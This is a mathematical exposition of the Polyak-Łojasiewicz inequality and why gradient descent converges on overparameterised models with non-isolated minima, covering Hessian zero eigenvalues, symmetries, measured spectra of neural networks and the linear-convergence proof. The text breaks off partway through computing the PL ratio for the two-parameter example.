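# The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition and the convergence of gradient methods when minima are not unique

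## Loss functions, gradient descent and models with more parameters than data

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is an inequality in mathematical optimisation that relates a function's steepness at a point to its height above its minimum. Where it holds, gradient descent, the basic algorithm for training neural networks, reduces that height exponentially fast. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, whose 2016 paper gave the condition its present name, trace it in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026) to separate 1963 publications by Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz.

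Machine learning researchers adopted the condition because it does not require the minimum to be unique. Older textbook proofs usually assume a unique minimum, but large neural networks tend not to have one because they can have so many parameters that infinitely many settings fit the training data equally well.

### The loss and its derivatives

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its p parameters form a vector w = (w1, …, wp), a point in the p-dimensional space R^p. The training data supply a vector y of n target numbers, and for each w the model produces a vector F(w) of n outputs. Here n counts outputs, not examples, so a classifier that gives ten scores to each of 1,000 photographs has n = 10,000. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, treat training as trying to solve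 F(w) = y, a system of n equations in p unknowns.

A loss function measures how badly a given w fails at this. The squared loss is

f(w) = (1/2)||F(w) − y||²,

where ||·|| is ordinary Euclidean length. The factor 1/2 is there only to cancel a 2 when one differentiates. Many authors also divide by the number of examples, which rescales the loss but leaves its minimisers where they were. Write f* for the infimum of f, the greatest number that f never goes below, and S for the set of all w at which f(w) = f*. S may hold one point or infinitely many. It may also be empty, since a function can approach its infimum without ever reaching it.

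The gradient ∇f(w) is the vector of the p partial derivatives of f. It points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. For the squared loss, the chain rule gives ∇f(w) = DF(w)ᵀ(F(w) − y), where DF(w) is the n-by-p matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Each entry of the gradient is therefore a sum of the current errors, each weighted by the sensitivity of its output to the corresponding parameter.

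The Hessian H(w) is the p-by-p matrix of second partial derivatives, and it describes curvature. For a small displacement v,

f(w + v) ≈ f(w) + ∇f(w)·v + (1/2)vᵀH(w)v.

When the second derivatives are continuous, the Hessian is symmetric, so it has p real eigenvalues with perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of f along its eigenvector. The surface curves upwards in every direction if all the eigenvalues are positive (the Hessian is positive definite) and downwards if all are negative (negative definite). If an eigenvalue is zero, f does not curve along its eigenvector, up to second order.

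A statistician who maximises a likelihood, or an engineer who maximises a reward, will state the classical condition for a well-behaved optimum as a negative-definite Hessian at that point. Minimising the negative of the same objective flips the sign of every eigenvalue, so the Hessian must instead be positive definite. From here on, "optimise" means "minimise".

### Gradient descent and its speed

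Gradient descent starts from some w(0) and repeatedly steps against the gradient:

w(k+1) = w(k) − η∇f(w(k)).

The positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a continuous curve called gradient flow, which solves dw/dt = −∇f(w). Along that curve, the chain rule gives df/dt = −||∇f(w)||², so the loss falls as long as the gradient is not zero. Proofs are often shorter for gradient flow, and authors commonly start with it and then adapt the argument to discrete steps.

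Gradient descent can overshoot a minimum because it takes discrete steps, whereas gradient flow cannot. Take f(w) = (λ/2)w² with a single parameter and curvature λ = 10. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.05 the factor is 0.5, so w halves. With η = 0.15 the factor is −0.5, so w crosses the minimum at each step but still converges to it. With η = 0.25 the factor is −1.5, and w diverges. The step size must therefore be below 2/λ, which is 0.2 here. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, give the general version for a minimum with a positive-definite Hessian. Gradient descent is stable there if η times the largest eigenvalue is below 2, and unstable if it is above 2.

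To choose η in advance one needs a bound on the curvature. A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

||∇f(w) − ∇f(v)|| ≤ L||w − v|| for all w and v.

For a twice-differentiable function, as Garrigos and Gower (2024), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, show, this forces every Hessian eigenvalue to lie between −L and L. It also puts a parabolic ceiling over the function:

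f(v) ≤ f(w) + ∇f(w)·(v − w) + (L/2)||v − w||².

Substituting the gradient step w − η∇f(w) for v in the upper bound shows that, with η ≤ 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)||∇f(w)||². L-smoothness is a mild assumption locally but a strong one globally. Even the model F(w) = w1·w2 has a squared loss whose curvature grows without limit far from the origin, so for neural networks L usually refers to some bounded region.

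The guarantee implies that the gradients tend to zero, because a loss with a lower bound cannot keep falling by a fixed amount, but a small gradient need not mean a small loss. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the example ε·log(1 + eʷ) for a small constant ε. Its slope never exceeds ε, yet for large w its value is roughly εw, which can be arbitrarily far above the infimum of zero. Any guarantee that the loss approaches its infimum therefore needs a further assumption relating the size of the gradient to the loss's height above that infimum.

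The speed at which the loss falls is often described as linear or sublinear. An error converges linearly if each step multiplies it by at most a fixed factor below 1. An error that goes to zero more slowly, for instance like 1/k after k steps, converges sublinearly. A linearly convergent error decays exponentially, so the name confuses newcomers. Bandeira and colleagues explain that "linear" refers to the number of correct digits, which grows linearly with the number of steps.

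| Steps k | Error that halves each step | Error equal to 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.05 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.01 |

The halving sequence takes 20 steps to bring the error down to one millionth, while the 1/k sequence takes a million. A linear rate can still be slow if its factor is close to 1. If each step removes only a millionth of the remaining error, the 1/k sequence has the smaller error from the second step until about step 16.6 million.

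Sublinear rates are what one gets from convexity alone. A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. For an L-smooth convex function with a minimiser w*, Garrigos and Gower prove that gradient descent with η ≤ 1/L satisfies

f(w(k)) − f* ≤ ||w(0) − w*||² / (2ηk),

a bound of the 1/k type. The functions w² and w⁴ show where the difference in speed comes from. Start gradient flow at w = 1 on each. On w² the loss after time t is e^(−4t), about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at t = 10. On w⁴ it is 1/(1 + 8t)², about 0.00015 at the same moment. The second curve is so flat at the bottom that the slope dies away before the height does. The PL inequality, (1/2)||∇f(w)||² ≥ μ(f(w) − f*) with a constant μ > 0, rules this out.

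### More parameters than outputs

A model is overparameterised if it has more parameters than training outputs, p > n. It interpolates the data if it fits every training output exactly, F(w) = y, which makes the loss zero.

The smallest example is the single equation w1 + w2 = 1 in two unknowns. Here F(w) = w1 + w2, y = 1, and the loss is f(w) = (1/2)(w1 + w2 − 1)². The set S is the line w1 + w2 = 1. Every point on it is a non-isolated minimum, meaning that other minima lie arbitrarily close to it. The Hessian is the 2-by-2 matrix of ones at every w. Its eigenvalues are 2 in the direction (1, 1), perpendicular to the line, and 0 in the direction (1, −1), along the line.

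The gradient of this loss is (r, r), where r = w1 + w2 − 1 is the error. A step of gradient descent therefore subtracts ηr from both parameters and multiplies the error by 1 − 2η. With η = 1/4, the error halves at each step. From (0, 0) the iterates go to (0.25, 0.25), then (0.375, 0.375), and converge to (0.5, 0.5). From (2, 0) they go to (1.75, −0.25), then (1.625, −0.375), and converge to (1.5, −0.5). The difference w1 − w2 never changes, so the iterates move straight towards the point on the line w1 + w2 = 1 nearest to where they started. Both runs converge linearly at the same rate, but to different solutions.

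If we also require w1 − w2 = 0 and w1 = 1, the three equations in two unknowns now have no common solution. The loss has exactly one minimiser, (2/3, 1/2), where it equals 1/12, and its Hessian has eigenvalues 3 and 2. Older theory was developed for this setting, where the loss is shaped like a bowl and its lowest point is the best compromise among the equations.

The same counting works for nonlinear models, with qualifications. Chemnitz and colleagues state that if a smooth model has p > n, then for almost every choice of targets y the set of exact solutions is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension p − n. They also state that when p < n, exact solutions typically do not exist and the global minimum is typically unique. The model F(w) = w1² + w2² with a single target shows why the result for p > n must allow for exceptional targets and empty solution sets. For y = 1 the solutions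 form a circle, of dimension 2 − 1 = 1. For y = 0, an exceptional target, the only solution is the origin. For y = −1 there are no solutions, because a sum of squares is never negative, and the loss has one isolated minimum at the origin with value 1/2. Overparameterisation makes interpolation plausible, but the model must also be flexible enough to produce the targets.

Not every large model is overparameterised. Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that networks with billions of parameters often train on datasets of comparable size. Such a network may have no exact solution, yet behave as if overparameterised early in training, while the loss is still high. Liu and colleagues proposed the term "almost over-parameterized" for this case.

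### Three meanings of convergence

When S is a single point, people rarely distinguish between convergence of the loss and convergence of the parameters. When S is a line or a surface of minimisers, there are three separate questions: whether the loss f(w(k)) tends to f*, whether the distance from w(k) to S tends to zero, and whether w(k) converges to a particular point of S.

For an L-smooth loss, if the parameters converge to a minimiser, their distance to the set of minimisers S tends to zero, and if that distance tends to zero, the loss tends to its minimum f*. The second implication follows from the quadratic upper bound at the minimiser nearest to w, which gives f(w) − f* ≤ (L/2) dist(w, S)². Neither converse holds. The function f(w) = w²/(1 + w⁴) has its only minimiser at w = 0 but decreases towards 0 for w > 1, so gradient flow from w = 2 goes to infinity. The loss tends to its minimum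 while the parameter moves ever further from the minimiser. Similarly, a path in the plane can spiral towards a circle of minimisers and keep going round, so that its distance to S tends to zero but it never converges to a point.

The loss and the parameters can also converge at different speeds. For L-smooth convex functions with a minimiser, the 1/k bound on the loss always holds, but the parameters may approach a minimiser arbitrarily slowly, as Bandeira and colleagues note, citing Yurii Nesterov.

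The first question can be answered decades before the last, as happened with Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent. This method, published in 1983, carries part of each step over into the next and improves the rate for convex losses from 1/k to 1/k². Whether its iterates converge to a single minimiser remained open for four decades, although plain gradient descent was known to do so on the same functions. Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, proved that they do, with heavy assistance from ChatGPT in finding the proof. The iterates stay in a bounded region, so they must come arbitrarily close to at least one point again and again, and any such point is a minimiser. The hard part was ruling out two such points, a and b. Jang and Ryu showed that the iterates' squared distance to a minus their squared distance to b tends to a limit. This difference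 is close to −||a − b||² when the iterates are near a and close to +||a − b||² when they are near b, so it can have a single limit only if a = b.

Minimisers that fit the training data equally well can give different predictions on new inputs, so it matters where the parameters settle. For example, a linear model with output w1x1 + w2x2 fits the single training input (1, 1) with target 1 exactly when w1 + w2 = 1. The two runs above ended at (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), which both fit that input perfectly. On the new input (1, 0), the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 1.5.

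## Why proofs that assume a unique optimum and a definite Hessian break down

The textbook proof that gradient descent converges quickly near a minimum tracks the distance from the current parameters to one minimiser, w*. It assumes that w* is isolated, meaning no other minimiser lies nearby, and that the Hessian H at w* is positive definite. Many statistical limit theorems for noisy gradient methods make the same assumptions. An overparameterised model that interpolates its data usually violates both.

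### The contraction argument

The gradient is zero at w*, so a first-order expansion around w* gives ∇f(w) = H(w − w*) + e(w), where the error e(w) shrinks faster than the distance ||w − w*||. Substituting this into the gradient step gives

w(k+1) − w* = (I − ηH)(w(k) − w*) − ηe(w(k)).

If H has eigenvalues λ1, …, λp, then I − ηH has eigenvalues 1 − ηλ1, …, 1 − ηλp. When every λi is positive and η < 2/max λi, these all lie strictly between −1 and 1. The linear part of the step then multiplies the distance to w* by at most ρ, the largest of their absolute values. Close enough to w*, the error term adds at most (1 − ρ)/2 times the distance, so the whole step multiplies the distance by at most (1 + ρ)/2, which is below 1. The next iterate is therefore closer to w*, so the same bound applies again and the distance shrinks geometrically.

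In a small enough ball around w*, a gradient step also shrinks the distance between any two points by a fixed factor. A map that does this is called a contraction, and it can leave at most one point in place, because the distance between two unmoved points would not shrink. But a gradient step leaves every minimiser in place, since the gradient there is zero. If the ball contains a second minimiser, the step cannot be a contraction under any measure of distance, and w* cannot attract every point in the ball, because the second minimiser does not move.

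*Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2024) points out that non-isolated minima also rule out a definite Hessian. The Hessian H measures how the gradient changes as w moves. The gradient is zero all along a curve of minimisers, so H times the curve's tangent vector is zero, and H has a zero eigenvalue. The corresponding factor 1 − η·0 equals 1 for every step size η.

Along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, the linearised gradient step multiplies the error by exactly 1. Consider f(w1, w2) = (1/2)w1² + c·w2⁴, whose Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 1 and 0 for every c. With c = 0, the minimisers form a line and gradient descent converges linearly to a point on it. With c = 1, the origin is the only minimiser and w2 converges to it sublinearly. With c = −1, the origin is a saddle point and w2 moves away from it. The linearised step at the origin is the same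 in all three cases, so no argument that uses only the linearisation can establish convergence.

### Counting the zero eigenvalues

For the squared loss, differentiating twice splits the Hessian into two parts:

H(w) = DF(w)ᵀDF(w) + Σᵢ (Fᵢ(w) − yᵢ)∇²Fᵢ(w).

The first part, the Gauss-Newton matrix, contains only first derivatives of the model and has no negative eigenvalues. The second part weights the curvature of each output by that output's error. At an interpolating solution all the errors are zero, so the second part vanishes and H = DFᵀDF.

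Liu and colleagues use this formula to derive a lower bound on the number of zero eigenvalues. The matrix DF has n rows, so its rank is at most n, and so is the rank of DFᵀDF. The Hessian therefore has at least p − n zero eigenvalues. A model with p = 1,000,000 parameters that fits n = 50,000 outputs has at least 950,000 of them, so at least 95% of the factors in the linearised step equal 1. If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, then DF·v = 0, and moving the parameters along v changes no training output to first order.

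When a model has fewer parameters than outputs, comparing the two counts does not imply that the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. Liu and colleagues observe that local minima are then generally isolated and have a positive-definite Hessian, so the contraction argument applies near each of them.

### Curved sets of minimisers

Gradient descent can still converge at a guaranteed rate when the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. The Hessian of the loss (1/2)(w1 + w2 − 1)² has one at every point, but the loss is convex, and convexity alone guarantees a 1/k rate. Karimi and colleagues arrived at the PL condition from such cases, while looking for the simplest proof that gradient descent converges linearly on least squares problems. Nonlinear models have losses that are not convex, which Liu and colleagues call "essentially" non-convex because convexity fails in every neighbourhood of a minimiser.

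If a convex function takes its lowest value at two points, it takes that value on the whole segment between them. So if the loss is convex on a ball around a minimiser w*, the minimisers in that ball form a convex set. A curved line or surface is not convex, because some segments between its points leave it. The loss therefore cannot be convex near w* if the solution set S is curved there. This argument does not apply to linear models, because their solution sets are flat.

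The smallest nonlinear example has two parameters and one output, F(u, v) = uv, with target 1. The loss is

f(u, v) = (1/2)(uv − 1)².

Its minimisers form the hyperbola uv = 1. The points (1.1, 0.909) and (0.909, 1.1) lie on it to three decimals, but their midpoint, about (1.0045, 1.0045), has uv ≈ 1.009 and a positive loss. Moving the two points closer together reduces the loss at the midpoint, but it stays positive as long as the points are distinct.

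The Hessian has v² and u² on its diagonal and 2uv − 1 in the other two places.

| Point (u, v) | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 and 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0 | 4.25 and 0 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.018 | 1.43 and 0.19 |
| (1.01, 1.01) | 0.0002 | 2.06 and −0.02 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.022 | 2.63 and −0.21 |

The determinant of the Hessian is (1 − uv)(3uv − 1), which is negative wherever uv exceeds 1. The loss therefore curves downwards in some direction at points arbitrarily close to every minimiser.

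Liu and colleagues also give an algebraic argument. For a single output, the error term in the Hessian takes both signs near a solution, because the output is slightly too large at some nearby points and slightly too small at others. The Gauss-Newton part has rank at most 1, so if the output's own Hessian has rank above 1, the Gauss-Newton part cannot offset the error term in every direction, and a negative eigenvalue appears on one side of the solution set or the other. This happens for the output uv, whose Hessian has rank 2. For n outputs, their general theorem requires DF to be nonzero at the solution and at least one output to have a Hessian of rank above 2n. In the model with a million parameters and 50,000 outputs, that rank must be above 100,000.

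Gradient descent still converges quickly in the example. With η = 1/4, a run from (1.1, 1.1) passes through (1.042, 1.042), (1.020, 1.020) and (1.010, 1.010), roughly halving the error at each step. The negative curvature at these points lies along (1, −1), while the gradient lies along (1, 1), where the curvature is strongly positive. The classical theory fails here, but the PL inequality holds near the curve and will account for the speed.

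### Adding weight decay

One could try to restore the assumptions by changing the loss. Weight decay adds a small multiple of the squared length of the parameter vector, which here gives

g(u, v) = (1/2)(uv − 1)² + (λ/2)(u² + v²).

For λ between 0 and 1, both partial derivatives are zero at exactly three points, all with u² = v². The origin is a saddle, and the other two points, (s, s) and (−s, −s) with s = √(1 − λ), are minimisers. At each minimiser the Hessian has diagonal entries 1 and off-diagonal entries 1 − 2λ, so its eigenvalues are 2 − 2λ and 2λ. Both are positive, so the contraction argument applies.

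The resulting rate is poor. With λ = 0.0001 and η = 1/4, the error across the old valley still halves at each step, but the error along the valley is multiplied by only 0.99995, so a tenfold reduction takes about 46,000 steps. The slower of these two rates determines the classical bound, even though the fit to the data may already be excellent. From (2, 0.4), the first step cuts the original loss from 0.02 to about 0.00005, and the run then spends tens of thousands of steps drifting along the valley towards (s, s). A proof based on the distance to (s, s) captures this slow drift but not the rapid drop in the original loss.

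The region where the new loss is convex is also tiny. At a point (t, t), the curvature of g along (1, −1) is 1 + λ − t², which is negative once t² exceeds 1 + λ. With λ = 0.0001, the curvature turns negative about 0.00014 from the minimiser. The penalised minimum misses interpolation by λ, so reducing λ brings the solution closer to interpolation, but it also shrinks both this region and the rate.

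In larger models, weight decay may not isolate the minima. Suppose u and v are vectors in the plane and the model's output is their inner product. Rotating both vectors by the same angle changes neither the output nor the sum of squares, so the penalised minimisers form a circle, u = v with ||u||² = 1 − λ. The contraction argument fails again for the same reason.

### Dividing out symmetries

The valley in the two-parameter example comes from a symmetry. Multiplying u by a positive constant c and dividing v by c leaves the product uv unchanged. If we treat all settings related in this way as one and describe them by m = uv, the loss becomes (1/2)(m − 1)². This function has one minimiser and its second derivative there is 1, so the classical argument applies.

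The same repair works for some larger problems. Rebjock and Boumal describe it for matrices of bounded rank, which can be written as a product LRᵀ of two thin factors. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the factors leaves the product unchanged, so each product has infinitely many factorisations. A two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another, has the same symmetry. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, counted the flat directions of such a network at a minimum. With N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs, it has N² + NC parameters, and its symmetries generically account for all N² zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. For N = 20 and C = 3, 400 of the 460 eigenvalues are zero. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026)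 gives a consistent bound of at most 60 nonzero eigenvalues for this network.

Dividing out symmetries helps only if every flat direction comes from a symmetry, which is generally not the case in overparameterised models. For example, the linear regression model w1x1 + w2x2 has no symmetries, because any change to its parameters changes its prediction on some input. Yet with the single training input (1, 1), its minimisers form a line. They predict differently on some other inputs, so it makes little sense to treat them as the same point.

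Nonlinear networks also have far fewer exact symmetries than linear ones. A hidden unit with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values by zero, has only one continuous symmetry, the rescaling of its incoming weights against its outgoing ones. Kühn and Rosenow gradually turned their 460-parameter linear network into a ReLU network and followed the Hessian's eigenvalues at a perfect fit, averaging over infinitely many random inputs. Of the 400 directions that were flat in the linear network, the 20 rescaling directions stayed exactly flat and the other 380 acquired positive curvature, mostly small. Dividing out the symmetries here leaves a positive-definite Hessian, but its many small eigenvalues worsen the convergence rate.

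Even unlimited data does not always remove the excess flat directions. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, studied a three-layer ReLU network with d inputs and d units in each hidden layer, which learns to reproduce the sum of its inputs' positive parts. He analysed the expected loss over all Gaussian inputs, so the number of outputs to fit is effectively infinite and p − n no longer implies any flat directions. At a family of global minimisers, the Hessian still has at least d(d + 2) zero eigenvalues, and the network's symmetries do not explain d² of them. For d = 100, at least 10,200 of the 20,301 eigenvalues are zero, and symmetries account for about 200 of these zeros. The minimisers remain non-isolated after one divides out the symmetries.

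When a model has more parameters than outputs, its Hessian always has zero eigenvalues at interpolation. Arjevani's result shows that a model with fewer parameters than outputs can also have them, because the architecture can make some parameters redundant however much data there is.

### Measured spectra of trained networks

Researchers observed these flat directions well before they could explain them. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) computed exact Hessians for networks of 18 to 434 parameters that separated two clusters of points. After training, all but two eigenvalues were close to zero, and enlarging the network only added more eigenvalues near zero. They found the same pattern in networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, and warned that theory assuming a non-singular Hessian would need modification.

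A year later, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, linked the many zero eigenvalues to the rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix and the large eigenvalues to the number of classes in the data. The second link depends on the cutoff used to decide which eigenvalues are large. For ReLU networks of roughly 4,000 parameters with 2, 5, 10 and 20 classes, a hand-chosen cutoff gave 2, 5, 10 and 21 large eigenvalues, whereas cutting at the widest gap gave 3, 6, 11 and 4. They also found small negative eigenvalues long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, so training had not reached a minimum. One would also expect small negative eigenvalues near a curved solution set, where the errors that multiply the outputs' curvature are small but not yet zero, as at (1.01, 1.01) in the two-parameter example.

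Kühn and Rosenow have since examined a ReLU network with 410,880 parameters, trained to classify CIFAR-10 images with 53% test accuracy. They removed the activations to obtain a linear network whose flat directions they could calculate. With the inputs rescaled so that 100 directions carried most of their variation, the calculation gave about 900 directions of high curvature, 0.2% of the total. Apart from nine outliers, the leading 900 eigenvectors of the real network's Hessian were almost perpendicular to the calculated flat directions. They computed only the top 5,000 eigenvectors, but these covered 95% of the 900 predicted directions, so nearly all of the remaining 406,000 must be close to flat.

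The rank count cannot explain this result, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with ten scores each, which makes 500,000 outputs, more than the network has parameters. Kühn and Rosenow attribute most of the flatness to symmetries of the linear network that hold approximately in the real one. These approximate symmetries do not make the classical proof work, because they change the loss slightly and so one cannot divide them out. The network has only 256 exact rescaling symmetries, one for each hidden unit.

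Arjevani raises a problem with curvature measurements on ReLU networks. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at its kink, where it does not exist. Automatic differentiation, the standard way of computing derivatives in software, skips the kink. But the kinks contribute curvature to the average over many inputs. For a unit that outputs the positive part of x − w, with x drawn from a standard Gaussian, the average output has second derivative 0.40 at w = 0, while automatic differentiation returns zero. Published Hessian spectra may therefore make the expected loss look flatter than it is.

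The Hessian of a large language model is too big to write out. With 168 million parameters, it would have about 28 quadrillion entries. Researchers instead multiply it by random vectors and use the Lanczos algorithm to estimate the spectrum from the results. Each product takes about as much computation as two gradients. More iterations resolve finer detail, especially among small eigenvalues.

The most detailed such measurement comes from Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a language model with 150 million parameters, not counting its input and output tables, on 3 billion tokens (word fragments), and resolved its spectrum over six orders of magnitude. The spectrum often split into a group of large eigenvalues, whose number depended on vocabulary size, and a long tail that fell off as a power law. Such a tail has no clear boundary between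 curved and flat directions. If the smallest resolved eigenvalue is a millionth of the largest, then gradient descent with η equal to 1 over the largest removes a millionth of the error in that direction per step, and needs about 2.3 million steps to reduce it tenfold. The classical bound does not apply if the eigenvalues further down are exactly zero, and is too weak to be useful if they are merely tiny, so the distinction makes little practical difference.

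Meterez and colleagues found that a quadratic approximation of the loss, rebuilt at intervals during training, could predict progress over up to a tenth of the run, and was much more accurate late in training than early. They kept only the Gauss-Newton part of the curvature, which makes the approximation convex. Local linear analysis can therefore still be informative about the loss even where it cannot prove convergence to a particular point.

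Measurements on even larger models are cruder. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from a single random seed, and Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, did the same for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. They found very large negative eigenvalues, which would place the model far from any minimum of the loss they measured. But they used short passages from Wikipedia, not the model's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

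The amount of data used for the measurement may also matter. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) compares spectra of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of its training corpus. Both the largest eigenvalue and the share of negative curvature grew as the data shrank. Granziol and Juarev saw no meaningful change in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model when they increased the data from 1% of their sample to 30%. Both measurements on the giant models used only ten Lanczos iterations, enough to locate the extreme eigenvalues roughly but far too few to separate zero eigenvalues from small positive ones.

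## The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality and why it makes the loss fall exponentially

The contraction argument fails for overparameterised models because it tracks the distance to one minimiser and needs positive curvature around it. The PL inequality involves neither. A function f with infimum f* satisfies it with constant μ > 0 if, for every w,

(1/2)||∇f(w)||² ≥ μ(f(w) − f*).

If the inequality holds only for w in some region, f satisfies the condition locally there. Taking square roots gives ||∇f(w)|| ≥ √(2μ(f(w) − f*)), so the height of a point above the infimum sets a minimum slope there. With μ = 1, the slope must be at least 2 at height 2 and at least 0.2 at height 0.02. The slope can shrink to zero as f(w) approaches f*, but no faster than the square root of the remaining height.

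At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so the inequality implies f(w) = f*. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum, which rules out saddle points and local minima that are not global. But a function can have this property without being PL. For example, the only stationary point of w⁴ is its global minimum, but w⁴ is too flat near that point to satisfy the inequality.

Many other conditions for linear convergence refer to the minimiser nearest to w. In their retrospective, Karimi and colleagues note that when a function is non-convex, several minimisers may be equally near. For example, the centre of a circle of minimisers is equally close to all of them. The PL inequality avoids this difficulty because it compares only the slope and the height at w.

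We call (1/2)||∇f(w)||² / (f(w) − f*) the PL ratio at w, for any w that is not a minimiser. The inequality holds with constant μ when every PL ratio is at least μ. If f is L-smooth, every PL ratio is also at most L, because a gradient step with η = 1/L lowers the loss by at least ||∇f(w)||²/(2L) and cannot take it below f*. So μ ≤ L, and the condition number κ = L/μ is at least 1. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant multiplies L and μ by the same constant and leaves κ unchanged.

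### Origins

Three mathematicians published versions of the condition in 1963. Polyak gave it as an example of an assumption under which gradient descent converges linearly. Łojasiewicz showed that real-analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point, satisfy an inequality of this type near any critical point, possibly with a different exponent. Leżański used such a condition for gradient methods in Banach spaces, which include infinite-dimensional spaces of functions.

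Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt first called the condition "strong invexity", since a smooth function is invex exactly when all its stationary points are global minima. That name already had another meaning, and they then found the papers by Polyak and Łojasiewicz. One conference rejected their paper, *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, before another published it in 2016. The name "Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition" then caught on almost at once.

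### The proof

Suppose f is L-smooth and PL with constant μ. By the quadratic upper bound, each gradient step with η ≤ 1/L satisfies

f(w(k+1)) ≤ f(w(k)) − (η/2)||∇f(w(k))||².

The PL inequality replaces (1/2)||∇f||² by the smaller quantity μ(f − f*):

f(w(k+1)) ≤ f(w(k)) − ημ(f(w(k)) − f*).

Subtracting f* from both sides gives

f(w(k+1)) − f* ≤ (1 − ημ)(f(w(k)) − f*),

and applying this k times gives

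f(w(k)) − f* ≤ (1 − ημ)^k (f(w(0)) − f*).

With η = 1/L, each step multiplies the remaining loss by at most 1 − 1/κ, so a tenfold reduction takes at most about 2.3κ steps. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, calls the proof "strikingly easy". It does not use convexity, a unique minimiser or second derivatives. It bounds the loss rather than the distance to a point, so drifting along a valley of minimisers does not weaken the bound.

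The proof uses the inequality only at the iterates, so a local PL condition is enough if the iterates stay in the region where it holds. Whether they stay there depends on how far the parameters move.

The same substitution works for several related methods. Karimi and colleagues observed in 2016 that choosing the step size that lowers the loss most at every step does at least as well as η = 1/L and doesn't require knowing L. They also analysed an algorithm that updates one randomly chosen parameter at a time. With p parameters, each update multiplies the expected loss by at most 1 − μ/(pL), where L now bounds the curvature along each coordinate.

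The factor 1 − 1/κ can be improved. In *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization*, Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2022) treated the worst-case reduction in one step as an optimisation problem. The unknowns are the losses and gradients at the start and end of the step, and the constraints come from smoothness and the PL inequality. For η = 1/L they obtained the factor (2κ − 2)/(2κ + 1), which is about 1 − 1.5/κ when κ is large, so a given reduction in the loss is guaranteed in about a third fewer steps. Their formula for the best step size gives about 1.15/L for large κ, but this improves the factor only to about 1 − 1.54/κ. With all three factors, the number of steps is still proportional to κ.

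### Gradient flow and the converse

For gradient flow the argument takes one line. The loss falls at the rate ||∇f||², which is at least 2μ(f − f*), so

f(w(t)) − f* ≤ e^(−2μt) (f(w(0)) − f*).

One gradient step of size η corresponds to time η of the flow. Over that time, the flow's bound shrinks by a fraction of about 2ημ, twice the shrinkage guaranteed for the discrete step. The discrete proof gives up half the decrease to allow for curvature. The quadratic upper bound gives a decrease of at least η(1 − Lη/2)||∇f||², so under PL each step multiplies the gap between the loss and its minimum by at most 1 − ημ(2 − Lη). For very small η, this factor is about 1 − 2ημ, as it is for the flow.

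The converse also holds. If gradient flow satisfies this bound from every starting point, then f is PL with constant μ. The two sides of the bound are equal at t = 0, and the left side never exceeds the right afterwards, so the left side must initially fall at least as fast. The left side initially falls at rate ||∇f(w(0))||² and the right side at rate 2μ(f(w(0)) − f*), so ||∇f(w(0))||² ≥ 2μ(f(w(0)) − f*). This is the PL inequality at w(0), and w(0) was arbitrary. Ben Nejma (2025), in *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity*, credits this equivalence to Polyak's 1963 paper.

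Abbaszadehpeivasti and colleagues establish that the PL condition is also necessary for gradient descent to shrink the loss exponentially from every starting point. L-smoothness bounds a function below by a parabola, as well as above, so a gradient step of size η can lower the loss by at most η(1 + Lη/2)||∇f(w)||². If a step from any point w multiplies the gap f(w) − f* by at most ρ < 1, then it lowers the loss by at least (1 − ρ)(f(w) − f*). Combining the two bounds gives the PL inequality with constant (1 − ρ)/(η(2 + Lη)).

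So no weaker assumption can guarantee that an L-smooth loss shrinks by a fixed factor at each step from every starting point. The loss can still shrink this way during an individual run when the condition fails somewhere off that run's path, as the two-parameter example shows.

### The two-parameter example

For the loss f(u, v) = (1/2)(uv − 1)², the gradient is (v(uv − 1), u(uv − 1)). Its squared length is (u² + v²)(uv − 1)², so

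(1/2)||∇f(u, v)||² = (u² + v²) f(u, v).

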